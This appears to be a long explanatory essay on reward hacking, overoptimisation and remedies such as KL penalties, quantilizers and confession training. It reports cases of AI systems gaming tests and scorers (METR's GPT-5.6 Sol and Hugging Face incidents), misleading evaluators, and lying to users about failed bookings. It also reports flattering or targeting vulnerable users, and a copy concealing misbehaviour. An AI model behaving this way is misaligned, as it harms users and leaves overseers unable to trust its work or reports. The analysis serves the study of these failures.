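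Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100. For illustration, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The agent's objective counts only revenue and engagement. As the agent shifts resources towards them, the total first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the agent continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each, the other two fall to 0 and the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

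Optimising the same incomplete objective produced a gain of 4 points and then a loss of almost 6. The theorem describes the end of this process, so it does not imply that every use of an incomplete evaluation is harmful. It also matters less if the neglected attributes cannot fall very low, or if improving the measured attributes improves the neglected ones too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw two remedies from the model. The first is to make the agent leave the ignored attributes unchanged, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. But if diversity and well-being stay at 7 in the example, revenue and engagement cannot rise above their starting total of 2, so the remedy prevents the loss but also any gain. It also requires the agent to protect attributes that nobody has listed for it.

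The second remedy is to revise the objective as the work proceeds. The principal rewards the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use, and changes the list before the agent moves too far. In the example, the principal should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, since a wasteful agent could ruin diversity for a trivial gain in revenue. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the principal to react, and must not interfere with the revisions. Finally, the principal has to know which attribute matters most at the moment. This takes less knowledge than a complete specification, but is still difficult for someone who struggles to judge the work.

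### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues carried out the classic measurements of how true value changes under optimisation, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stood in for human raters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then either selected answers that scored highly on a small reward model or trained a model to produce them, and scored the results with the gold model.

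They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each output is after optimisation, p(y), with how likely it was before, p₀(y):

KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) ).

It is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Choosing the best of N costs log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is about 6 for N = 1,000. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

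- best of N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast the small model's errors reduce them. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best of N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. After the peak, the small model's score continues to rise while the gold score falls, a decline known as overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

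Larger reward models and more data generally raised the gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger agent did not overoptimise more. Agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between the two scores. This is surprising if you expect a more capable agent to exploit its judge faster, but both agents were small by today's standards.

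The fall also rules out the normal model as a full explanation, because true value never declines in that model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, so that the features that fool a reward model also make the answer worse.

Later work confirms the general pattern but limits where the formulas apply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train an agent directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. When fitted to how often GPT-4 preferred the agent's answers, the reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

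The role of data was less clear in the 2022 results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the agent may move. They prove matching bounds, up to constants, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards. They then tested the relation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. If they are right, data buys little extra room. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by about 12 per cent. The formula levels off at the limit instead of falling, so it indicates where the gains end but not how much damage lies beyond.

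A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge creative writing and then trained writing models on their verdicts. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold judge, which served as the reference standard, on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced writing models that the gold judge rated higher. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and the gold judge was itself a model.

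### Two arguments that failure is unavoidable

Two papers from March 2026 make much more general claims. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any agent optimised under a finite evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation does not cover, leaving the principal worse off than under the best possible allocation of effort. They assume that quality has N dimensions, the evaluation produces fewer than N numbers, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited.

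The proof works because of a further assumption, that the reward gives no weight at all to some dimensions the principal values. The number of figures reported can't be what drives the result, because an evaluation that reports only U, the true value, satisfies all four assumptions, and an agent that maximises it divides its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang reply that a single score lets the agent optimise in only one direction, but one direction is enough if it is the right one. The difficulty is finding a score that points in that direction, which was already the difficulty before the theorem.

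The loss may also be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward covers only the first, at its true weight. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent is driven partly by the reward and partly by the principal's real objective. If these two motives count equally, the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on the rewarded dimension, and total value is 5 per cent below the best possible. If the reward counts for 90 per cent, the loss is 23 per cent. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent is worse than before training in either case, because it compares the agent with an ideal rather than with its starting point. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the loss shrinks when effort on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one.

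They add that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. When they do, the share of interactions that anyone checks approaches zero. How much this matters depends on how important the unchecked interactions are, which the count does not measure.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the more alarming case of an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. In one of their examples, an agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes.

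Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the principal's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v).

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. V is the lowest acceptable value, v is slightly above the value to expect from maximising an arbitrary objective, and D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses whose chances of heads are V and v. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or as many yes-or-no comparisons. Collecting that many would be laborious but possible. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount by supposing that a single safe outcome could take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes as alternatives.

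The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Real preferences don't work this way, and Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by dividing outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and values are independent across groups. In the formula, p then becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group.

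If the agent can nearly always find some way to keep the grid running safely, p is close to 1, and the minimum in the example falls from millions of bits to two or three. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay tiny, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups of outcomes, but not for one as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody has tampered with the simulator". The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about an extremely capable agent whose principal's preferences generalise poorly, but it does not establish that every learned objective leads to catastrophe.

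They also prove that, however little information the designer provides, there is some objective and some limited amount of pressure under which the agent does better than it would uninformed, as long as some of the best uninformed ways of acting are better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find that objective or that amount of pressure.

### Choosing how hard to push

Economists recommend weak pay incentives for some jobs in which measured work competes with unmeasured work, and there are similar ways to limit optimisation in training. All of them require an estimate of the work's true value that the agent has not been trained against, which might come from experts who spend an hour on each of a few hundred outputs. Without that estimate, a designer sees only the score, which keeps rising after the work has started to get worse.

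Training can penalise the agent for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The agent then maximises its average score minus λ × KL, where KL is the divergence from the reference and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best response gives each output y a probability proportional to p₀(y)e^(B/λ), where p₀(y) is the output's probability under the reference and B is its score. High-scoring outputs become more common, but outputs that the reference would hardly ever produce stay rare.

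In the normal example, the true value after such training is 1/λ and the divergence is 1/λ² nats. With λ = 1, the agent gains 1 in true value at a divergence of 1 nat, and with λ = 0.5 it gains 2 at 4 nats. With a perfect judge, it would have gained 2.8 at the same 4 nats. A strong penalty thus reduces the gain, and it most discourages good work that is unlike anything the reference would write.

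A KL penalty can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If the reference reaches a score of a million once in a trillion outputs, an agent that does so once in 10,000 raises its average score by 100 while diverging from the reference by only about 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails an agent can earn an arbitrarily high average score this way with almost no KL divergence, while its true value stays near the reference's. Capping the score prevents this, but it is a drawback when large values are sometimes real. A trading agent, for example, would learn to ignore very large profits and losses.

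To choose λ, a designer can train at several strengths, estimate the true value at each and plot it against KL. The right setting is near the peak, or somewhat before it if mistakes would be serious. The designer should revisit the setting when the data changes, though Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that even a much larger data set justifies only a small increase in the KL budget. A budget chosen for one method doesn't carry over to another, because methods differ in how much KL they use. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more than best-of-N selection for the same improvement.

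With **early stopping**, the designer saves copies of the agent during training and keeps the one with the best estimated true value. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than early stopping in their experiments, since agents trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at any given KL. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Stopping training at the right time can matter a great deal. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the writer's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The judge in that run had been trained for the task, but by then training with an untrained judge had produced a better writer, rated 542. However, an agent stopped early misses whatever it would still have learned. Skills improve at different rates, so the best time to stop for one task may be too early for another.

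More frequent checks let a designer stop closer to the peak, and Raychev and colleagues checked every ten steps. But choosing the best of about 47 saved copies is itself best-of-N selection, so the winner will look better than it is, and the designer should estimate its value again on fresh tasks. Instead of stopping at the peak, the principal can also collect new judgements on the agent's current outputs and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round brings less improvement.

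**Sampling from the top fraction.** A quantilizer ranks a reference model's possible outputs by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, instead of picking the highest-scoring output. Marklund and colleagues cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers among earlier proposals for limiting optimisation.

A quantilizer is guaranteed to make no output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. If the reference produces a disastrous output once in a million times and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer produces it at most once in 10,000, even if the judge gives it the highest possible score. Best of N similarly makes no output more than N times as likely.

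In the normal example, sampling from the top 1 per cent gives an average true value of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. With the rare faults added, a tenth of the top 1 per cent is faulty, but sampling from it still averages 1.7, while the best of 1,000 averages 0.8. If the top fraction q shrinks to 0.1 per cent, nearly everything in it is faulty and the gain disappears. Kwa and colleagues' result about rising thresholds generalises this.

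So q should be well above the rate at which the reference produces outputs that fool the judge, and at least the reference's rate of disasters divided by the rate the principal can accept. Both rates are hard to measure when they are low, so being cautious means choosing a larger q and accepting less improvement. A small q also requires more sampling, since finding one output in the top 1 per cent takes about 100 attempts. The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With q at 10 per cent, three steps can make a disastrous sequence 1,000 times as likely, so it is safer to generate whole plans and sample among those.

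## Signs that a trained agent is working on the judgement

To tell whether training has improved an agent's work or only raised its scores, the designer needs to score outputs from before and after training with both the evaluation used in training and a slower, better-informed one. If both scores rise, the work has probably improved. If only the training score rises, the agent has learned to win approval without doing better work.

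The comparison is easiest when the work is simply right or wrong. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, s the share of correct outputs that the evaluators pass, and f the share of wrong outputs that they pass. Then

approval = c × s + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose half the outputs are correct, and the evaluators pass 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Approval is 60 per cent. If training raises accuracy to 75 per cent and the evaluators' pass rates don't change, approval rises to 70 per cent. But approval also reaches 70 per cent if accuracy stays at 50 per cent and the evaluators begin to pass 60 per cent of the wrong outputs. A designer who sees only the approval rate can't distinguish these two cases, so the designer needs to track f, the false positive rate.

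The false positive rate can also rise simply because the agent is getting better at the task. An improving agent tends to stop making obvious mistakes first, and the mistakes that remain are harder to spot. A fair comparison therefore uses questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training.

A second evaluation is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's blind spot. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A second camera would have exposed this, but watching the same clips for longer might not have.

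### When evaluators pass more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) made this comparison with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had already established the right answers. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

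The training rewards were weaker than these standards. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing only the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check a program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with a person's verdicts almost as strongly as another person's verdicts did (0.59 compared with 0.63).

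The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

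| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators passed | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

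Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers by contradicting itself or citing irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

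Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, using the same methods. Accuracy improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from training in general.

### What happened when the task was repaired

The experiment had larger flaws than readers of the paper could have known. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend it and noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 per cent of the questions. They found that the original code gave the agent only a short opening piece of each story and gave the reward models none of it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question.

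Chandna and colleagues gave both the agent and the reward model the full text. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer passages, and had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the training score rose, the opposite of the original result.

They then removed the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because here the text was missing and the hacking did not occur. The older model or the way it answered must also have contributed.

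Chandna and colleagues replicated the question task with the general reward but did not repeat the human study. They found milder faults in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They did not retrain the programming model with these faults corrected, so the programming result is less secure than it looked, though nobody has shown it to be wrong.

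Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended restricting the information as realistic, because people often can't check a long source either. That is true of some evaluations. The human results are also still striking, because the evaluators had the passage and yet passed more wrong answers. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training on human ratings has this effect. The agent didn't have the story, so it could rarely raise its score by being right, but it could still raise it by arguing more persuasively. It was like the weak writer in the plagiarism example, who has the most to gain from copying.

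A designer can check for this before training by giving a capable person exactly what the agent will see and asking whether they can do the task. A second person, who sees only what the evaluator will see, can try to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Agents rewarded by their users

Companies can also train a model on feedback from its users, such as a thumbs up. This makes it easier for the model to exploit individual weaknesses, because it usually knows nothing about a paid rater, but a user may have told it a great deal about themselves. The best-known result is sycophancy, flattering people or agreeing with them whether or not they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

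Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more harmful versions of this behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on ratings from language models playing the users. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted support for it. As a booking assistant, it learned to say that a booking had gone through when the software had failed, since the user could not see the error. In the other two settings, it left out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering, and agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

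The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hide this almost completely, because the overall rate of harmful answers would be only 2 per cent even if the model harmed every vulnerable user and nobody else.

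Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user was vulnerable. When only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the tests showed no change at all. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling instead.

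A better test would give the agent the same request from different kinds of users and compare its answers. It should include users like those who supplied the training feedback, because the agent learned from that feedback whom to treat differently.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result does not depend on one small model. But no real people took part, and the researchers concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. An experiment with real users would be expensive and ethically difficult, so the closest evidence comes from companies that have trained models on their users' reactions for commercial reasons.

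Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would mark an answer with a heart (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a moderate weight received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with none, and the version with the highest weight received 28 per cent more. Scores from a separate helpfulness model fell in both of these versions, and fell further at the highest weight. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both.

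The prediction of hearts was very accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its correlation with the hearts that users actually gave was 0.95. The trouble lay in what hearts measure. People often use one to end a conversation warmly, and when Han and colleagues pushed the reward too hard, the chatbot began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The users' approval was real, but the falling helpfulness scores suggest that the answers did not become more useful. (The helpfulness model was itself trained on people's preferences, so it is an independent check but not a measure of true value.)

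*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later account of Meta's chatbots, describes similar faults. Predictions of whether users would give a thumbs up agreed well with the developers' main reward model in comparisons of successive chatbots, but the developers found the predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it once they had a final answer, which favoured long answers over useful questions. They also gave it at the end of conversations, when flattery was common. The developers kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

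Both accounts support the general finding of Williams and colleagues that training on user approval can favour the wrong behaviour. Neither tests the most worrying part of that finding, that a chatbot can learn to single out vulnerable users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

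Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and let a small number of users try the model. The test results generally looked good, and the users liked the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called the release the wrong decision.

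The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing, whether people liked the answers. The expert testers were better informed, since they had thought about how the model ought to behave and spent a long time with it, but they had only an impression to weigh against the numbers. OpenAI has since promised to let such impressions block a release even when the user trials look good.

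OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Users can tell immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good. Asking the same users again later would take little effort and give them time to judge the results, although those the chatbot has persuaded may still approve.

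The episode is good evidence that these problems can reach a widely used product. It is weaker evidence of their cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment.

### Agents that study how they are scored

In the cases so far, training shaped outputs to suit a person's taste. Agents that can run software may also be able to interfere with the test itself. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, met this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

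METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

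| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement, because when a model passes a test by cheating, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the cheat as a failure may underrate the model, and counting it as a success assumes a skill that nobody observed. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

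A falling rate of detected cheating would be just as hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, it might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It noted that OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

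The following month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

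By then the agents had a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They held back from using it because they believed the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the answers. They were trying to defeat a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work to examine and relied heavily on AI systems to read them. They admit these systems were often unreliable, so broad findings, such as the agents' interest in the scorer, are more trustworthy than exact counts.

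Neither of METR's reports shows that training caused the behaviour, because METR did not compare the same model before and after the relevant training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether an incident can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced the behaviour. For now, the clearest evidence about cause comes from experiments on small models, while the evidence from the newest systems is mostly about how they behave.

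### Telling the explanations apart

If an agent gets undeserved approval only because people happen to miss its mistakes, those mistakes should not become more favourable to its score during training. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant based on Llama models. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had private information about the cheapest product. This information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the question open. The researchers compared the assistant's claims before and after training it for immediate user satisfaction.

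| What the assistant's information said | Claims the feature is present, before | Claims the feature is present, after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Nearly all the new errors favoured the sale. The assistant became much more likely to claim that a missing feature was present, while the share of cases in which it denied a feature that was present fell from 3.7 to 1.2 per cent. Because the three situations were equally common, its information supported about 73 per cent of its claims that a feature was present before training, and only 39 per cent afterwards.

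Liang and colleagues also estimated what the assistant believed by asking it a separate multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to each answer. These beliefs changed much less than its claims. They propose a measure of the gap, the Bullshit Index,

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives a statement and whether the model asserts it. An honest model that is misinformed scores near 0, because it asserts what it believes. So does a consistent liar, whose claims are reliably the reverse of its beliefs, and the sign of r distinguishes the two. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. The answer to a multiple-choice question is only a rough guide to what a model believes, but the results are hard to explain as simple ignorance.

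The task may have been badly specified, leaving the agent no good way to do what the designer wanted. The repaired reading task is the clearest example, since the agent's accuracy rose once it had the full story. Faulty tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face incident. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible by accident. Researchers can test this explanation by repairing the task and training or running the agent again.

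A faulty task explains why an agent would look for a shortcut, but it doesn't make the shortcut acceptable. People often set impossible tasks by mistake, and they need the agent to tell them when they have. If an honest report of failure scores the same as no work at all, any shortcut that might pass will have a higher expected score.

Wen and colleagues considered whether their evaluators had made less effort with the trained model's outputs. People judging programs spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540 for the untrained model's) and wrote slightly more tests. People judging answers to the reading questions used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. This rules out a drop in effort, but it also suggests that the time limit was too short. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time would have helped. A designer could test this by giving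 similar evaluators the same outputs with a longer limit and measuring how far the false positive rate falls.

Ratings can be unreliable even without time pressure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings used for training and found that people's inconsistencies were systematic. For 18.6 per cent of the prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful. This bias exists before the agent has learned anything, so it can't by itself explain why the same evaluators make more mistakes after training. But the agent can learn to exploit it during training, so unreliable ratings can contribute to an agent working on the judgement.

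**Agents that know the shortcut is unwanted.** Some agents recognise a rule and break it anyway. METR found agents that joined the Hugging Face attack after recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the rules. The therapy experiment provides weaker evidence. The model still gave good advice to most users, so it had not forgotten how, but this doesn't prove that it regarded its other advice as wrong.

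A designer can ask the agent, in a separate conversation, whether a shortcut is allowed, and then rerun the task with that shortcut explicitly prohibited. If the agent stops taking the shortcut, the original instructions may have been unclear. If it continues even though it can state the rule correctly, clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough. METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the comparison needs several versions of the instructions.

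Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs from their trained model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly in earlier research on a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. Wen and colleagues' model may not have represented its programs as flawed, or it may have represented the flaws in a way the probe had not learned to recognise.

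## Giving the principal the agent's reasons

In the plagiarism case, a principal who knew which book the agent had copied would score the copy at 0.1, and the agent would score higher by writing its own story. The most direct remedy is therefore to give the principal what the agent knows. Christiano considered several ways to do this when he described the informed oversight problem.

### Reading the agent or asking it to explain

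The principal could inspect the agent's computation for evidence of copying, because copied text must have passed through the agent's memory. Arbital describes the same idea and its main drawback, which is that the principal would have to understand how the agent's mind works. A neural network's memory is a long list of numbers, with no labels showing which book the text came from.

Alternatively, the principal could train a separate system to explain the agent's outputs. If this explainer saw only the finished story, it would have to search the library, just as the principal would. It therefore needs access to the agent's computation, but the principal has to train it to interpret that computation without being able to check its interpretations.

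The agent already knows which book it used, so Christiano also considered training the agent to explain itself. It hands in an explanation with its work and receives the reward

B + λ × Info,

where B is the principal's evaluation after reading the explanation, Info measures how much the explanation told the principal that it did not already know, and λ sets how much this counts. In Christiano's example, the explanation consists of annotated sources. The agent lists the texts it drew on and notes what it took from each.

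The plagiarism case illustrates the problem. Suppose notes on harmless sources have an informativeness of 0.1, and notes that name the copied book have one of 0.8.

| What the agent hands in | Reward | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story with its sources | 0.6 + 0.1λ | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Copied story, copied book left out | 0.8 + 0.1λ | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Copied story, copied book named | 0.1 + 0.8λ | 0.5 | 1.7 |

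If λ is below 1, the agent does best by copying and not naming the book. If λ is above 1, it does best by copying and naming the book, because a copied story gives it something important to disclose. No value of λ makes the original story the best choice.

This failure depends partly on the numbers. If the notes on an original story had an informativeness of 0.4, because the agent could describe how it worked out the plot, the original story would win for any λ between about 0.67 and 1.25. But the designer would have to know that range, which would differ from task to task. The designer also needs a way to measure Info that does not count a persuasive falsehood as information.

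### Separate rewards for the work and the explanation

The conflict arises because the agent maximises the sum of its evaluation and the informativeness of its explanation. Christiano therefore proposed rewarding the two separately, so that the agent chooses its output only to improve the evaluation and its explanation only to be informative. The agent writes its notes after finishing the story, and the story's score no longer gives it a reason to leave the book out of them. If the principal reads the notes before scoring the story, the copy scores 0.1 and the original scores 0.6.

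The training method must then keep the two rewards separate, which takes some care when one network writes both the story and the notes. If training credits the choice of story with the reward for its notes, the agent again learns to copy so that it has something to disclose. If training credits the notes with the story's score, the agent learns to leave the book out of them.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment along these lines. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.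 A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

In the plagiarism case, the principal would therefore score the story without using the confession. The copy would still score 0.8, and the agent would get a further reward for naming the book. Training would keep favouring copies, although the principal would now know about them. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. The designer still has to use what they reveal to fix the task or the evaluation.

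Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that deceives one judge may still be honest with another, because honesty is often the easiest way to earn the confession reward. They imagine a programming problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50 per cent chance, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose that a false denial would also fool the judge of the confession half the time. The model can instead admit that it cheated and show exactly how. If the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

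Confession training thus pays the agent to hand over the proof of bad work that it would otherwise keep to itself.

### What the confessions revealed and what they left out

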